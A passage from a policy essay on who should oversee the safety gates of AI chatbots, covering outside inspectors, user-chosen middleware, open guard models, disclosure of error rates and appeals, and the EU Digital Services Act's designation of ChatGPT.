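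The layer doesn't remove the dependence on providers either, because they would have to send their traffic through it. A law could require this, but it could also require providers to admit inspectors.

### Signals inside the model

Developers can object that the best evidence of misuse is inside the model, where only they can look. Sawaf agrees that serious oversight has to reach inside the model and that only the provider can do this at present, but he argues that an outside layer could be designed to have the same depth of access. However, the layer he describes receives only what passes between the user and the model.

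A layer limited to that text would lose the benefits of a probe. Anthropic's gate with a probe needed far less compute than its text classifiers and resisted testers at least as well. An outsider can't run a probe without the model's internal activity, and a developer has good reasons not to stream that activity to another organisation, including the risk that somebody will steal the model.

Dividing the work could avoid much of this problem. An outside inspector could approve the policy and keep a secret set of test requests, while the developer ran the probe on its own machines. Suppose the developer reports that its gate catches 95% of a certain kind of attack. The inspector sends 500 such attacks through ordinary accounts, and the gate catches 430. A gate as good as reported would catch about 475, give or take ten, so either the report is wrong or the developer is running a different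 gate. The inspector learns this without reading any user's conversations. The accounts have to look ordinary, because a developer that recognised them could apply a stricter gate.

### Gates that users choose

A proposal for social media offers a different model, in which no single organisation controls the gate. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that sit between a platform and its users and decide what each user sees. *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller 2021) gives the examples of a family-friendly version of Facebook run by Disney and a fact-checking layer from a news organisation that the user trusts.

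Critics worried that middleware would spread falsehoods. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scholars reckon with democracy and social media*, Harvard researchers Robert Faris and Joan Donovan thought Fukuyama had understated how bad actors manipulate debate. Stanford HAI's *Radical proposal middleware could give consumers choices over what they see online* reports a related concern that some services would deliberately promote fake news. Fukuyama answered that his aim was to reduce the power of the largest platforms, not to eliminate false statements.

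Keller supports the idea but lists four unsolved problems: handling huge amounts of platform data, paying the providers, covering the cost of reviewing content, and protecting the privacy of users' friends. An earlier project failed over the cost of reviewing content. In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web with lists from organisations they trusted, such as a church or Planned Parenthood. The organisations never produced the lists because the work was hard, thankless and unpaid.

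*Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) also lists echo chambers and harassment as risks. It notes that middleware depends on the large platforms cooperating, and that most of them haven't embraced it.

Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, did cooperate. Since 2023 it has let anyone build a feed for others to use, and people have built more than 100,000. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 of these creators and two developers of feed-building tools. The creators were unpaid hobbyists who got little feedback and lacked the detailed data that Bluesky has. Most feeds simply match keywords. In 2024 third-party tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of all feeds, so most feeds depended on tools that their creators did not run.

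Some of these problems are smaller for AI services. A conversation with a chatbot mostly contains the user's own words, so friends' privacy is less of a concern. A guard model can also judge each message as it arrives, so nobody has to review the whole web in advance. But someone still has to pay for the computing and maintain the policy.

The bigger difference is that a chatbot can help its user harm other people. Someone giving up gambling may want a gate that blocks betting tips, and nobody else needs a say in that, but someone who wants to make a nerve agent will choose the loosest gate available. User-chosen gates therefore make sense for adding restrictions to a minimum that the user can't remove, but they can't safely replace the developer's protection against weapons.

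### Open guard models and their limits

Open guard models make this kind of choice practical. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, modify it and use it under a permissive licence. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* emphasises that organisations can apply their own policies instead of OpenAI's, and that nobody can withdraw the model once it is public. Mozilla.ai's software tool, documented in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, takes a written policy and returns a verdict of violation or safe. A parents' association could write and publish a policy for teenagers, and any app that let users add a gate could offer it.

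This would give users more control than earlier middleware. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) observes that in most such systems someone else defines the categories and thresholds, and users only pick from presets. With an open guard, users can write new categories, although most will probably still choose a preset.

A community that writes the policy still doesn't fully control how the guard applies it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a general-purpose model ranks its developer's instructions above its users'. The developer's rules may therefore override the community's. An open guard reduces this problem because the community controls the whole prompt, but the guard's training still affects how it interprets words such as "encourage".

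Neumann and colleagues also worry that volunteer moderators, who learn their community's norms by arguing over difficult cases, will lose that practice when a model decides. Moderators may even start rewording their rules to suit the model. The paper recommends that models assist human moderators and that people be able to contest decisions. It presents no experiment, but this advice is sensible for anything more serious than spam.

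### What a checkable gate discloses

Whoever holds the gate, outsiders need five things to check it. The table compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI make public:

| Disclosure | What outsiders need | What the two developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The rules the gate applies, with dangerous details reserved for inspectors | General usage policies, and some classifier rules in research papers |
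| Error rates | False positives and missed harms, by category and language | Occasional research results, but no regular series on their transparency pages |
| Change log | The date, reason and measured effect of each change | Announcements of some major changes |
| Notice | A message to the user that the gate acted, and under which rule | Anthropic announces Fable 5's fallback; OpenAI warns users who repeatedly break its rules |
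| Appeal | A person who can reverse the decision, and figures on the results | Appeals against account bans |

Publishing the policy helps attackers somewhat, and Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators keep their instructions private for this reason. A developer can publish the rules and still withhold the threshold and the examples closest to the boundary.

The figures that developers do publish are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals from January to June 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were wrong could be higher or lower, because people who know they broke the rules probably appeal less often, and some people with a good case give up. The figures also cover only account bans, so they leave out a chemist who hasn't been banned but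 whose questions the gate keeps blocking.

OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error, but for the company's moderation model it gives a 42% improvement on an internal test and no error rate. An outsider can't tell whether the model wrongly flags one harmless text in ten or one in a thousand. According to the report, a person reviews appeals against account terminations. For 2025, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the data.

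People also need a way to report harm that the gate missed, and someone has to answer those reports if they are to help correct it. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test in which the campaign group posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful answers through OpenAI's EU form. The test was small, and CCDH is a critic of the industry.

### What EU law requires

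The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some of these disclosures, though it was written mainly for services that carry other people's content. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks, including those to minors, mental health, elections and fundamental rights. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that an outside auditor must examine the service every year, approved researchers can request data, and fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue. This oversight is much closer to the inspector in banking or medicine than to Sawaf's layer.

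It isn't clear how far these duties cover the gate on ordinary conversations, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and many chats involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law.

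The DSA also lets users take some moderation disputes to certified independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its remit, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. A toxicologist could go there if YouTube removed her lecture on nerve agents, but if a chatbot's gate blocked her questions while she was preparing the lecture, she would have to complain to the developer.
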